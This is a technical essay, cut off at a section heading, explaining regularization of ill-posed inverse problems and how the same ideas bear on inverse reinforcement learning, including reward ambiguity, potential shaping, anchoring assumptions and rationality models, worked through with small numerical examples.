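# Regularization as a model for making ill-posed alignment problems tractable

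## What makes a problem ill-posed, and what does regularization do about it?

Regularization is the standard mathematical remedy for problems that cannot be solved from the available data alone. Many of these are inverse problems, which involve working back from observed effects to their hidden cause. A hospital scanner measures how X-rays weaken as they pass through a body, and a computer uses those measurements to reconstruct the tissue inside. A seismologist uses tremors recorded at the surface to infer what the rock below is like. The rule that turns the hidden cause into the observed effects is called the forward map, and physicists know it well in both cases. Running it backwards is harder because different causes can have the same effects, or effects so similar that measurement error hides the difference. Regularization adds an assumption, such as that the hidden cause is small or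 smooth, to select one stable answer among those the data allow.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want, face a problem that looks similar. One way to describe human values to a machine is to let it infer them from human behaviour, but behaviour too may have several causes. Whether regularization carries over to this problem depends on exactly what it does in mathematics and what it does not solve.

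### Hadamard's three conditions

The usual test for whether a problem is ill-posed comes from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. As *Ill-Posed Problems in Early Vision* (Bertero, Poggio and Torre, 1988) states it, a problem is well-posed if a solution exists for all data in a given class, the solution is unique, and it depends continuously on the data, so that the error in the solution shrinks to zero as the error in the data does. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

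School algebra is enough to show the failures. The equations x + y = 2 and x + y = 3 have no common solution. The equation x + y = 2 alone has infinitely many. Instability is less familiar, and this pair shows it:

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.0001y = 0.0001, so the solution is (1, 1). If the instrument that supplied the last figure had read 2.0002 instead, the same subtraction would give y = 2, and the solution would be (0, 2). A change of less than 0.004% in the data moves the solution by a distance equal to its original length. This happens because the two equations describe almost parallel lines, so a tiny shift in one moves their crossing point a long way.

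Strictly speaking, this pair is ill-conditioned rather than ill-posed, because the solution does change continuously with the data, only very fast. Bertero and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the condition number, which caps the ratio of the relative error in the solution to the relative error in the data. Here it is about 40,000. The solution can be truly discontinuous only when the unknown has infinitely many components, as a whole curve does. Their example is differentiation. Adding a ripple ε sin Ωx with a height ε of 0.001 and a frequency Ω of one million leaves a curve looking the same but changes its slope by up to 1,000 in either direction. Once a computer replaces the curve with a finite list of numbers, the problem becomes merely ill-conditioned, and the conditioning generally gets worse as the list gets longer, so more data points of the same kind need not help. Mathematicians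 treat severe ill-conditioning and ill-posedness with the same tools.

In his 1911 lectures at Columbia University, published as *Four Lectures on Mathematics* (1915), Hadamard argued that calculations "can have no meaning in their applications" if an infinitesimal error completely changes their results.

### The Tikhonov functional

The best-known repair carries the name of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. Write b for the data, x for the hidden cause and A for the forward map, here a matrix. The double bars stand for length, so that ||x||² is the sum of the squares of the entries of x. An ordinary least-squares fit looks for the x that makes ||Ax − b||² as small as possible. Tikhonov's method looks for the x that minimizes

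||Ax − b||² + λ||x||²

The first term measures misfit to the data. The second is the regularizer, here a penalty on size. The positive number λ, the regularization strength, sets how much the penalty weighs against the fit. Jin (2023) proves in the lecture notes *Topics in Numerical Analysis II* that this functional has exactly one minimizer for every λ above zero. Jin also states that the minimizer varies continuously with the data, but leaves the proof as an exercise. All three of Hadamard's conditions therefore hold for this new problem, though the original problem still fails them.

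Regularizing the unstable pair of equations with λ = 0.01 gives a solution of about (0.9975, 0.9975) for the reading 2.0001, and the same solution to within 0.0001 in each entry for 2.0002. The matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it scales inputs in different directions, are about 2 and 0.00005, because both equations depend almost entirely on the sum of x and y and barely on their difference. Exact inversion multiplies each component of the data by 1/s, where s is the singular value, so it magnifies any error in the weak direction, the one with the smaller singular value, 20,000 times. Jin's formula for the regularized solution replaces 1/s with s/(s² + λ), which hardly changes the factor for the strong direction but reduces it from 20,000 to 0.005 for the weak one.

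The penalty makes the calculation more stable but biases the result. If the true pair were (0, 2), the method would still return two numbers just below 1, because the penalty is lower for a small, even pair than for a larger, uneven one, and the data are too weak to outweigh that difference.

How much the penalty decides is plainer still where the data leave the answer completely open. Take the single equation x + 2y = 4. The functional is

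(x + 2y − 4)² + λ(x² + y²)

and at its minimum the derivatives with respect to x and y are both zero:

(x + 2y − 4) + λx = 0
2(x + 2y − 4) + λy = 0

Together these give y = 2x, and substituting this into the first line gives (5 + λ)x = 4. The solution is therefore (4, 8)/(5 + λ). With λ = 5 it is (0.4, 0.8), where the values are small but the fit is poor, since x + 2y is 2 instead of 4. As λ goes to 0, the solution tends to (0.8, 1.6), which satisfies x + 2y = 4 exactly.

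We can replace x² + y² with |x| + |y|, a penalty that statisticians use when they expect most of the unknowns to be zero. A unit of y adds the same penalty as a unit of x but contributes twice as much towards reaching 4, so x is 0 at the minimum. For λ below 16, the solution is (0, 2 − λ/8), which tends to (0, 2) as λ goes to 0.

| Candidate (x, y) | x + 2y | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
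|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 1.6) | 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 16 | 4 |

All four candidates fit the data perfectly, so checking them against the data can't distinguish (0.8, 1.6) from (0, 2). The choice between them depends on the penalty. Someone who reports only the chosen pair and its perfect fit leaves out why that pair was chosen.

### The null space

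Adding any multiple of (2, −1) to a solution of x + 2y = 4 gives another solution, because raising x by 2 and lowering y by 1 leaves x + 2y unchanged. For example, subtracting 0.4 times (2, −1) from (0.8, 1.6) gives (0, 2), and adding 0.6 times the same vector gives (2, 1). The changes to the hidden cause that don't affect the data make up the null space. Bertero and colleagues call its members "invisible objects" because they produce an image of zero. Measuring x + 2y more accurately or more often would not help choose among the solutions, but measuring a different combination, such as x − y, would identify the right one.

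Jin's proof also shows that the Tikhonov solution's component in the null space is exactly zero. This zero comes from the penalty, since the data are as compatible with a large component as with none. It is therefore an assumption about something the data do not show, even though it can look like caution. Other penalties can give a nonzero component, as the absolute-value penalty did with its −0.4. Bertero and colleagues allow for regularizers that do this, but they consider the procedure physically plausible only when the constraint describes a real physical property of the solution.

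According to *Deep Null Space Learning for Inverse Problems* (2018), every stable method makes such a commitment, because it uses prior information about the unknown, either explicitly or implicitly. An engineer who has never written down a penalty may therefore still have built one into the procedure. The prior information may be a set to which the solution must belong or a quantity that the solution should keep small. The classical methods are a special case in which the admissible set contains only causes with no component in the null space.

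### What the theory promises

Mathematicians require more than stability from a regularizer, because a procedure that returned (0, 0) for any data would be perfectly stable. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) adds convergence to Hadamard's list of existence, uniqueness and stability, and describes it as the solution being close to the original.

In Jin's version of the theorem, the error in the data has size δ, and δ and λ both go to zero, with λ shrinking slowly enough that δ²/λ also goes to zero. The Tikhonov solutions then converge to the minimum-norm solution x†, the smallest x that fits the exact data. The proof uses the fact that the Tikhonov solution minimizes the functional, so the functional's value there is no higher than its value at x†, which is at most δ² + λ||x†||². The misfit of the Tikhonov solution therefore goes to zero, and its squared length is at most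 δ²/λ + ||x†||². In the limit, it must fit the exact data and be no longer than x†, and only x† satisfies both conditions.

For other penalties, the same statement holds with "smallest" replaced by "lowest in penalty". The theorem shows that the limit is the minimum-penalty solution, which is not necessarily the true one. If the hidden cause in the example were really (2, 1), the Tikhonov method would still converge to (0.8, 1.6), about 1.34 away from the truth, as measurements of x + 2y became perfect. The gloss in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* holds when the original is the solution with the lowest penalty, or close to it. Whether it is depends on what produced the data, which the theorem doesn't address.

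Jin notes that convergence has no guaranteed rate without further conditions on the true solution. Under the usual extra condition, the error shrinks in proportion to the square root of δ, but such conditions are generally very hard to verify.

### The Bayesian reading

A penalty can look arbitrary, and probability theory offers one way to say what it means. Suppose that the data are b = Ax + noise, where each noise term has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Suppose also that before any measurement each entry of x has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². Bayes' theorem then makes the probability of x given the data proportional to

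exp(−||Ax − b||²/2σ²) × exp(−||x||²/2τ²)

The most probable x minimizes the sum of the two exponents with their minus signs removed. Multiplying that sum by 2σ² doesn't move the minimum and gives ||Ax − b||² + (σ²/τ²)||x||², which is the Tikhonov functional with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. λ is therefore larger when the instruments are noisier or the prior belief that x is close to zero is firmer. If both variances are 1 in the example, λ is 1 and the most probable pair is (0.67, 1.33). Tightening the prior to a variance of 0.1, with the noise variance still 1, raises λ to 10 and reduces the pair to (0.27, 0.53). The absolute-value penalty corresponds to a different prior, the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero.

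As the noise vanishes, the Bayesian becomes certain of x + 2y but learns nothing about position along the direction (2, −1), where the variance remains τ², as it was before the measurement. The full distribution shows this remaining uncertainty, which the single answer (0.8, 1.6) leaves out.

Not everyone who uses a penalty interprets it probabilistically. *Low Complexity Regularization of Linear Inverse Problems* (2014) does not model the unknown as random. It uses the penalty to restrict the search to plausible solutions and treats the Bayesian account as one interpretation among others. This disagreement matters less here than it may seem, because on either view somebody has to decide what counts as plausible before looking at the data.

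### From Hadamard to computer vision

Hadamard's requirement of stability grew out of his view of physics. In 1898 he studied the shortest paths on certain curved surfaces and found that an arbitrarily small change in a path's starting direction could alter its whole course. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Hadamard, Jacques* (2008), this troubled him because a physicist knows the starting conditions only approximately. Historians usually date the concept of a well-posed problem to a paper of 1902, although the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ill posed problems* gives 1923. The encyclopedia reports that Hadamard held that every mathematical problem corresponding to a physical or technological one must be well-posed, and that this cast doubt on whether ill-posed problems were worth studying.

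In 1943 Tikhonov showed that prior knowledge can restore stability. If the hidden cause belongs to a compact (roughly, suitably limited) set, and no two causes in the set have the same effects, then inversion is continuous on that set. David Phillips in 1962 and Tikhonov in 1963, both working on integral equations, introduced the penalty, which restores stability by discouraging large solutions rather than excluding them as the earlier method did. Statisticians independently developed a similar idea, which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard published in 1970 as ridge regression, a remedy for unstable estimates when explanatory variables are nearly copies of one another. *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018) places it beside Tikhonov's method in its short history of the field.

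The idea reached artificial intelligence through computer vision. A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat image, and many different scenes can produce the same image. The MIT memo *Ill-Posed Problems and Regularization Analysis in Early Vision* (Poggio and Torre, 1984) therefore described the first stage of vision as inverse optics. *Computational vision and regularization theory* (Poggio, Torre and Koch, 1985), published in *Nature*, presented early vision as a set of ill-posed problems that regularization can solve, using algorithms and analog circuits that might have counterparts in the brain.

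The later survey by Bertero and colleagues illustrates such a solution with edge detection. To find the edges in an image, a program has to measure how sharply the brightness changes, which means differentiating noisy data. They fit a curve to the brightness readings with a penalty on the square of its second derivative, which favours smooth curves, and then differentiate the fitted curve. They justify assuming smoothness on the grounds that the optics of a camera or an eye blur fine detail, so the noise-free image is smooth. Anyone can check this property of lenses without looking at the image in question.

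They also warned that regularization can reduce the effects of noise but cannot create information that was not already there. It can supply a stable derivative, but it cannot show which derivative a program should compute. For optical flow, the apparent motion of objects across an image, they preferred a method that made better use of the image data to one that relied on regularization alone.

### Reward functions, policies and inverse reinforcement learning

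To treat human values as the hidden cause, we need to represent them mathematically. The usual choice is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. For example, a commuter might be able to walk to work along a canal or down a busy street. Her reward function might assign the canal 3 on dry days and 0 when it rains, and the street 1 either way. The numbers describe what she values and how much more she values one thing than another.

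An observer can see only her behaviour, which can be described by a policy, a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Her policy may be to take the canal on nine dry days out of ten and the street whenever it rains. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the programmer supplies a reward function and the computer searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that could have produced it.

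The policy corresponds to the data b in the equations above, the reward function to the unknown x, and the planner to the forward map A. The planner maps a person's reward function to her policy and contains both her rationality and her biases. She may take the street on one dry day in ten because she values variety or because she wasn't paying attention, and the record of her walks fits either explanation.

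The correspondence is a loose analogy in two respects. Physicists can test a scanner's forward map on objects whose contents they know, but nobody knows a person's reward function in advance. The planner is also non-linear, because doubling every number in the commuter's reward function leaves her best route unchanged, whereas a linear map would double its output. Non-linearity affects what the theory can guarantee, since Jin's theorems concern linear forward maps. *Learned reconstruction methods for inverse problems* (2023) describes the difficulties of inversion as generally even worse in the non-linear case. Bertero and colleagues found that a regularized solution usually exists in that case, but a proof that it is the only one is usually missing.

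## Why do many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and how do methods pick one?

Inferring a reward function from behaviour can fail all three of Hadamard's conditions, even for an observer who knows exactly how a person turns values into choices. Suppose for now that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. Someone offered A or B then picks A with probability

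exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards and the rationality parameter β sets how sharply she favours the better option. Dividing by the probability of B and taking logarithms gives the log-odds of A, which equal β(r(A) − r(B)). With β = 1, a reward difference of 1 means that she picks A 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Suppose also that the observer knows β, although in practice nobody does.

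### Behaviour that no reward function fits

If someone always takes A over B, B over C and C over A, no reward function fits her choices, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Milder cycles fail too. If she makes each of these choices 73% of the time, the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would all have to be 1, but they always add up to 0. A program that searches for the best-fitting rewards would still return three equal rewards and predict 50% for every pair. Similarly, least squares gives x + y = 2.5 for the equations x + y = 2 and x + y = 3.

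A solution exists again if the reward for A may depend on what else is on offer, so that each pair counts as a separate situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some probability then has a reward function that explains it. Setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability gives one such function. This explanation can't fail, because it only restates the behaviour. The paper adds that if the person doesn't choose in the assumed way, the recovered reward is still well defined but may not be the one she acts on.

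### Potential shaping and the compatible set

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour even when that behaviour is perfectly consistent. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, leaves a person's best action unchanged. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Assuming Boltzmann rationality with a known β fixes the scale, since doubling the rewards would make an option chosen 73% of the time be chosen 88% of the time, but the constant remains undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

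More reward functions fit the same behaviour once actions have consequences. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of someone who moves from A to B, which may be because they like B or because they dislike A.

For example, suppose the commuter spends a free day at home or in the library and decides every hour whether to stay or move. Her discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 an hour from now is worth 0.9 to her now. If we change her reward function by subtracting 0.9 whenever she goes to the library, adding 0.1 for each further hour she stays there and adding 1 when she leaves, her behaviour would be exactly the same, even though the new rewards seem to describe someone who hates arriving at the library and loves leaving it. If she goes there and leaves an hour later, she loses 0.9 now and gains 1 in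 an hour, which is worth 0.9 now. The changes also cancel if she stays longer.

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Give each situation s any number f(s), its potential, and add f(s) − γf(s′) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example the potential is 1 for the library and 0 for home. Over a sequence of situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

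f(s₀) − γf(s₁) + γf(s₁) − γ²f(s₂) + γ²f(s₂) − …

Everything after f(s₀) cancels. What remains depends only on where she starts, so nothing she does can change it.

We can also derive every reward function that is compatible with a given policy. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in situation s. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

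Here E averages over the situations s′ that may follow, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′. A Boltzmann-rational person takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). V(s) is (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s,a)), summed over the actions, which is a smoothed version of the highest Q(s,a). Taking the logarithm of the policy gives (1/β) log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and substituting for Q gives

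r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

With enough data the observer knows π, and may also know β, γ and the chances of moving from one situation to another. V remains unknown because it depends on the reward. If the observer replaces V with an arbitrary function f, then Q(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + f(s), and since the action probabilities in each situation add up to 1, V(s) = f(s). The equations are consistent and give the policy π for every f. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the compatible rewards are exactly those obtained from some choice of f.

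One difficulty in the comparison with linear inverse problems is that the planner is non-linear. But if people are Boltzmann-rational with a known β, taking logarithms makes the problem linear. The compatible rewards are then one solution plus any element of the null space, which consists of the shaping terms f(s) − γE[f(s′)]. In the same way, the solutions of x + 2y = 4 are one solution plus any multiple of (2, −1).

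With |S| situations and |A| actions, there are |S||A| unknown rewards. The probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so the policy provides only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. This is |S| too few, one for each value of f. On the commuter's free day, there are four unknown rewards and only two independent probabilities to find them from. Watching her for years would make the estimates of those two probabilities more precise, but it wouldn't provide a third.

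Economists reached the same result separately while studying their version of the problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in it. Economists attribute random-looking choices to reasons the observer can't see, while machine learning researchers add a bonus for randomness to what the person maximizes. Kang proves that the two models predict the same behaviour, so no one could tell them apart from any record of situations and actions.

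For some purposes, this ambiguity does not matter. Shaping adds the same f(s₀) to the total for every policy, so it cannot change which of two policies is better, or by how much, while the environment and the discount factor stay the same. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved route quality by 16–24%. An application like this can suggest good routes without a true account of what drivers value. The ambiguity matters when someone interprets the inferred rewards as a person's values or uses them in a different environment.

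### Rare actions

Stability also fails because every reward in the compatible set contains log π(a|s), which is very steep near zero. If a person takes an action 1% of the time and the observer estimates 0.1%, the logarithm falls by about 2.3. With β = 1, that error is larger than the reward gap between an option someone chooses nine times in ten and its alternative. If an action never appears in the record, its estimated probability is zero, which no finite reward can produce.

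We can use an error bound from Shehab and colleagues to calculate how many observations in the same situation are enough to estimate the logarithm of an action's probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The bound gives about 900 for an action with a probability of 50% and about 2.2 million for one with a probability of 1%. The bound is conservative, but the usual normal approximation still gives a hundredfold difference, with about 380 observations for the first action and 38,000 for the second.

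Belomestny and colleagues restore stability by considering only policies that give every action at least probability α. Their bound on the squared error of the reward contains the factor log(1/α) + 2, which grows slowly as α shrinks. But they weight the error by how often the person takes each action. An error of 2.3 in the reward for a 1% action adds only about 0.05 to the average squared error, so the bound can be small while that reward is badly wrong. People almost never take the actions they most want to avoid, such as stepping in front of a lorry, and a machine that acts on the inferred reward needs accurate rewards for them.

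### How each method selects a reward

Ng and Russell's IRL algorithm of 2000 assumes a perfectly rational person and picks the reward function under which the observed policy beats the next-best alternative by the largest margin. Since doubling the rewards would double the margin, the method also needs a cap on their size. If someone always takes A over B and rewards must lie between −1 and 1, it returns 1 for A and −1 for B, though the person may have been almost indifferent. In effect, the method assumes that people had a lot at stake in their choices.

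Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, addresses a different ambiguity: several policies may match the recorded behaviour. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness. Each reward then has a unique policy, but more than one reward can still fit a given policy, as Belomestny and colleagues point out. Researchers call the technique entropy regularization, so it is easy to mistake for a regularizer on the reward, but in inverse-problem terms it is part of the forward map, which takes a reward to a policy.

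Maximum likelihood can't pick one reward, because all compatible rewards make the data equally likely. Researchers usually choose among them by writing the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as minutes walked and metres beside traffic, so that only the weights are unknown. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that for such rewards the squared error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. However, the paper measures this error by its effect on the fit, so an error in the weights that doesn't affect behaviour counts as zero.

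Adversarial IRL, a method from 2017, trains a neural network to distinguish an expert's actions from those of a program learning to imitate the expert. Kang shows that when the training succeeds completely, the network has learned log π, which the observer could have estimated directly from the record. Recovering a reward from log π requires further conditions, including that the reward depends only on the situation and that each action has only one possible outcome. If any condition fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

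Belomestny and colleagues propose a close counterpart of the minimum-norm solution. They choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighting each action by how often the person takes it. Exactly one reward satisfies this, and its component in the shaping directions is zero. For a person who picks A over B 73% of the time, with β = 1, this reward is 0.27 for A and −0.73 for B, while an unweighted penalty would give 0.5 and −0.5. They say the criterion chooses one representative of the compatible set, and do not claim that it removes the ambiguity.

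Economists more often fix the reward of one action, the anchor, in every situation. In John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, and its cost is part of the model rather than something to estimate. If the anchor's reward is 0, the formula for the compatible rewards becomes an equation for V alone:

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − (1/β) log π(anchor|s)

Here E averages over what follows the anchor action. The equation has exactly one solution, and the formula then gives all the other rewards. The assumption supplies |S| numbers, as many as were missing.

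The anchor doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit, but it does restrict what the person may value. Kang calls it "a normalization, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent, and it is true that every policy fits some reward function with the anchor at 0. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. For example, setting the street at 0 in all weathers implies that the commuter minds walking down it no more in the rain than in the sun, and her choices of route can't confirm this. The anchor sets |S| numbers, and |S| − 1 of them are claims about her. The remaining one is a harmless convention, since adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing in an environment that never ends.

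Measurements can sometimes supply these numbers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalizes the anchor by fixing an average reward across the actions in each situation. The paper suggests that in medicine, records of how patients fared under standard care could provide that average. This works if the recorded outcome measures what the reward is supposed to represent.

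Shehab and colleagues use sparsity in a harder case, where the reward function may change over time. Their algorithm looks for the explanation that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes. It starts at the end of the record and extends a period backwards until no constant reward function can explain the behaviour, then begins a new period. They tested it on a simulated 5-by-5 grid where the reward function changed five times in 50 steps. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. From 200,000 trajectories it found only about one on average, which made the preferences look more stable than they were. It needed eight million trajectories to find all five reliably.

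They also tried a low-rank penalty, which favours rewards built from a few features that need not be specified in advance. On two altered grids, the rewards found this way predicted behaviour better than those from two earlier methods, and almost as well as the true rewards. But they had built the true rewards from two features, so the assumption of few features was correct by design.

### An option that never came up

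A smaller example shows how much these choices can affect the result. A person offered A or B picks A 73% of the time and is never offered C. With β = 1, the data fix r(A) − r(B) at 1 but determine nothing else about the rewards. We can pick one reward function by minimizing the sum of squared rewards, either directly or after fixing one option's reward at 0.

| Rule | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) | Rank of C | Predicted chance of picking C over B |
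|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | between A and B | 62% |
| B fixed at 0, then smallest sum of squares | 1 | 0 | 0 | ties with B | 50% |
| A fixed at 0, then smallest sum of squares | 0 | −1 | 0 | ties with A | 73% |

All three rules fit the data perfectly. Fixing B at 0 is a harmless choice of starting point if we consider only A and B. But the penalty also pulls C towards 0, and therefore towards B. This anchor and the penalty together rank C, even though neither contains any information about it.

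Other penalties give different results. The sum of absolute values doesn't select a single answer, because (1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and every point on the line between them have the same total. The frequency-weighted penalty doesn't determine a value for C, because an option the person never takes has zero weight.

### Is human motivation low-dimensional?

The assumptions so far were chosen for convenience, but *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that one of them is true of people. It claims that evolution steered behaviour through a small number of narrow channels in the brain, so human motivation has few dimensions. If so, describing a reward function with a short list of features would reflect a real property of human motivation, just as assuming smoothness reflects a real property of an image that has passed through a lens. The author is confident about the direction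 of the argument but not about its numbers.

The numbers come from a bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. With k features, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, it guarantees success if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and 120 million for 10. That many demonstrations are enough, but fewer might also be, so the bound doesn't establish the essay's conclusion that learning complex values would be hopeless. The bound also concerns performing nearly as well as the demonstrator when the features are already known, which is possible without finding the right reward.

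Suppose the three options, A, B and C, are drinks and only one feature matters. If it is sweetness, with levels 3, 2 and 1, the person's preference for A over B implies a weight of 1, and C comes last. If it is price, at 1, 2 and 0 pounds, the weight is −1 and C comes first. In both cases one dimension is enough to determine where C ranks without a penalty, but the rank depends on which dimension it is. Knowing that motivation has few dimensions therefore helps only an observer who also knows what they are or has data that can reveal them.

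The essay's supporting evidence has a similar gap. It cites research on language models in which four components reproduced nearly the whole effect of training on human preferences, but this measures how a trained model represents preferences, not how many dimensions people's motives have. A commenter on the essay objects that a model may also have a single direction for elephants, though no single number could explain an elephant to someone who had never heard of one. The author proposes testing the claim directly. If motivation has about ten dimensions, predictions of people's answers to pairwise questions should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. That result would support the claim for questions like those people had answered, but not for an option that differs from them in some new way.

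### When more data can replace the penalty

For the three drinks, the simplest remedy is to offer the person a choice between B and C. If she picked C 88% of the time, C's reward would be 2 above B's and 1 above A's, and the penalty would determine only the constant added to all three rewards. More choices between A and B would not show how C's reward compares with theirs.

The same remedy can work for potential shaping if the observer sees behaviour in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward can be recovered up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Each environment has its own compatible set, and the true reward must belong to both:

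(1/β) log π₁(a|s) + f₁(s) − γ₁E₁[f₁(s′)] = (1/β) log π₂(a|s) + f₂(s) − γ₂E₂[f₂(s′)]

This gives |S||A| equations for only 2|S| unknown potentials. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not "sufficiently different" if shaping by some non-trivial pair of potentials changes the reward in the same way in both, because the data then can't identify the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two experts who share a reward function.

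On the commuter's free day, changing the discount factor is enough for an observer to tell which reward function she has. The altered reward function subtracted 0.9 for going to the library and added 1 for leaving. If γ falls to 0.5, the reward for leaving an hour later is worth only 0.5 in advance, so the alterations now reduce the total reward for a short visit by 0.4. She would therefore go to the library less often than with the original rewards.

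Her walk to work is different because her route doesn't affect the weather. Suppose she moves to a rainier city and the observer watches her there too. In each city, shaping still adds the same amount to both routes on a given kind of day. The observer can therefore learn how much she prefers the canal to the street when it is dry, but not whether she enjoys dry days more than wet ones, however much the two climates differ. To learn that, the observer would need to see her do something that affects the weather she gets, such as choosing where to live.

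Even with a suitable second environment, the observer must assume that the reward function is the same in both, because the equations hold only if it is. A commuter who has become less patient may also have changed her mind about libraries, and two experts who work in different environments may want different things.

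## What does an assumption about human rationality settle?

Even with behaviour from two environments, an observer can recover a person's reward function only by knowing how she turns rewards into actions. In inverse problems, this relation is called the forward map. The assumed forward map determines which reward functions fit the data, whereas a penalty only selects among those that fit.

Suppose an engineer believes that an instrument measures x + 2y when it really measures x − 2y. If it reads 4, Tikhonov regularization with a very small λ gives her about (0.8, 1.6). This pair fits her equation almost perfectly, but the real instrument would have read −2.4 for it. Neither more accurate readings nor a different penalty would reveal the mistake. She could find it by testing the instrument on a pair she already knew, but an observer modeling a person rarely knows any of that person's rewards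 to test the model against.

### How β changes the inferred reward

In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of picking A over B are β(r(A) − r(B)). Someone who picks A 73% of the time has log-odds of 1, so the gap between the two rewards is 1/β.

| Assumed β | Inferred r(A) − r(B) | The person this describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | chooses fairly carefully and slightly prefers A |
| 0.1 | 10 | chooses carelessly and strongly prefers A |
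| −1 | −1 | prefers B but tends to pick the worse option |

All three descriptions fit the person's choices perfectly. An observer can't even infer from those choices that β is positive, so an observer who says that the person prefers A is assuming that she tends to pick what is better for her.

If β is positive and the same in every choice, assuming the wrong value for it changes only the scale of the rewards, and A stays ahead of B. But people choose more carefully at some times than at others. Suppose she picks A over B 73% of the time at lunch, and C over B 62% of the time late at night. With β = 1 throughout, A's reward is 1 above B's and C's is 0.5 above B's, so A ranks first. If tiredness lowers β to 0.25 at night, C's reward is 2 above B's, and C ranks first.

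### Mistakes or hidden reasons

The formula doesn't explain why she sometimes picks B. A may be better for her, and she picks B by mistake 27% of the time. Rawat and Rust find this interpretation in Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007. Economists assume instead that she makes no mistakes. In their models, each option's reward has a second part that changes from one occasion to the next, perhaps with her mood or the weather. She can see this part but the observer can't, and she always picks the option with the higher total. If these hidden parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, her choices obey the Boltzmann formula exactly, and 1/β measures how widely the hidden parts vary.

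The two readings predict the same record of one-off choices, but only the first implies that a machine should choose for her. Let β be 1, r(A) be 1 and r(B) be 0. If she makes mistakes, she gets 0.73 on average by choosing for herself, and a machine that always brought her A would raise this to 1. If she has hidden reasons that average out to zero, choosing for herself is worth log(e¹ + e⁰), or 1.31, by the economists' formula, because she picks B only when B is better that day. The same machine would reduce this to 1.

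Machine learning researchers often derive the same formula from a bonus for randomness, but Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care how random their own choices are. They also mention a 2015 derivation by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which people choose imperfectly because learning about the options takes effort.

The planner also contains the person's beliefs. A commuter who wrongly thinks the canal path is closed will take the street, and an observer who doesn't know about her mistake will conclude that she dislikes the canal. Some recent IRL methods avoid modelling what people expect by learning directly from records of what happened after each action. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume what economists call rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

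A fixed noise model can still predict behaviour well. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues fitted one to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had set aside for testing. That is good evidence about where taxis will go, but it doesn't show whether a driver who took an unusual route made a mistake or had a reason for it.

### Inferring biases from a fixed list

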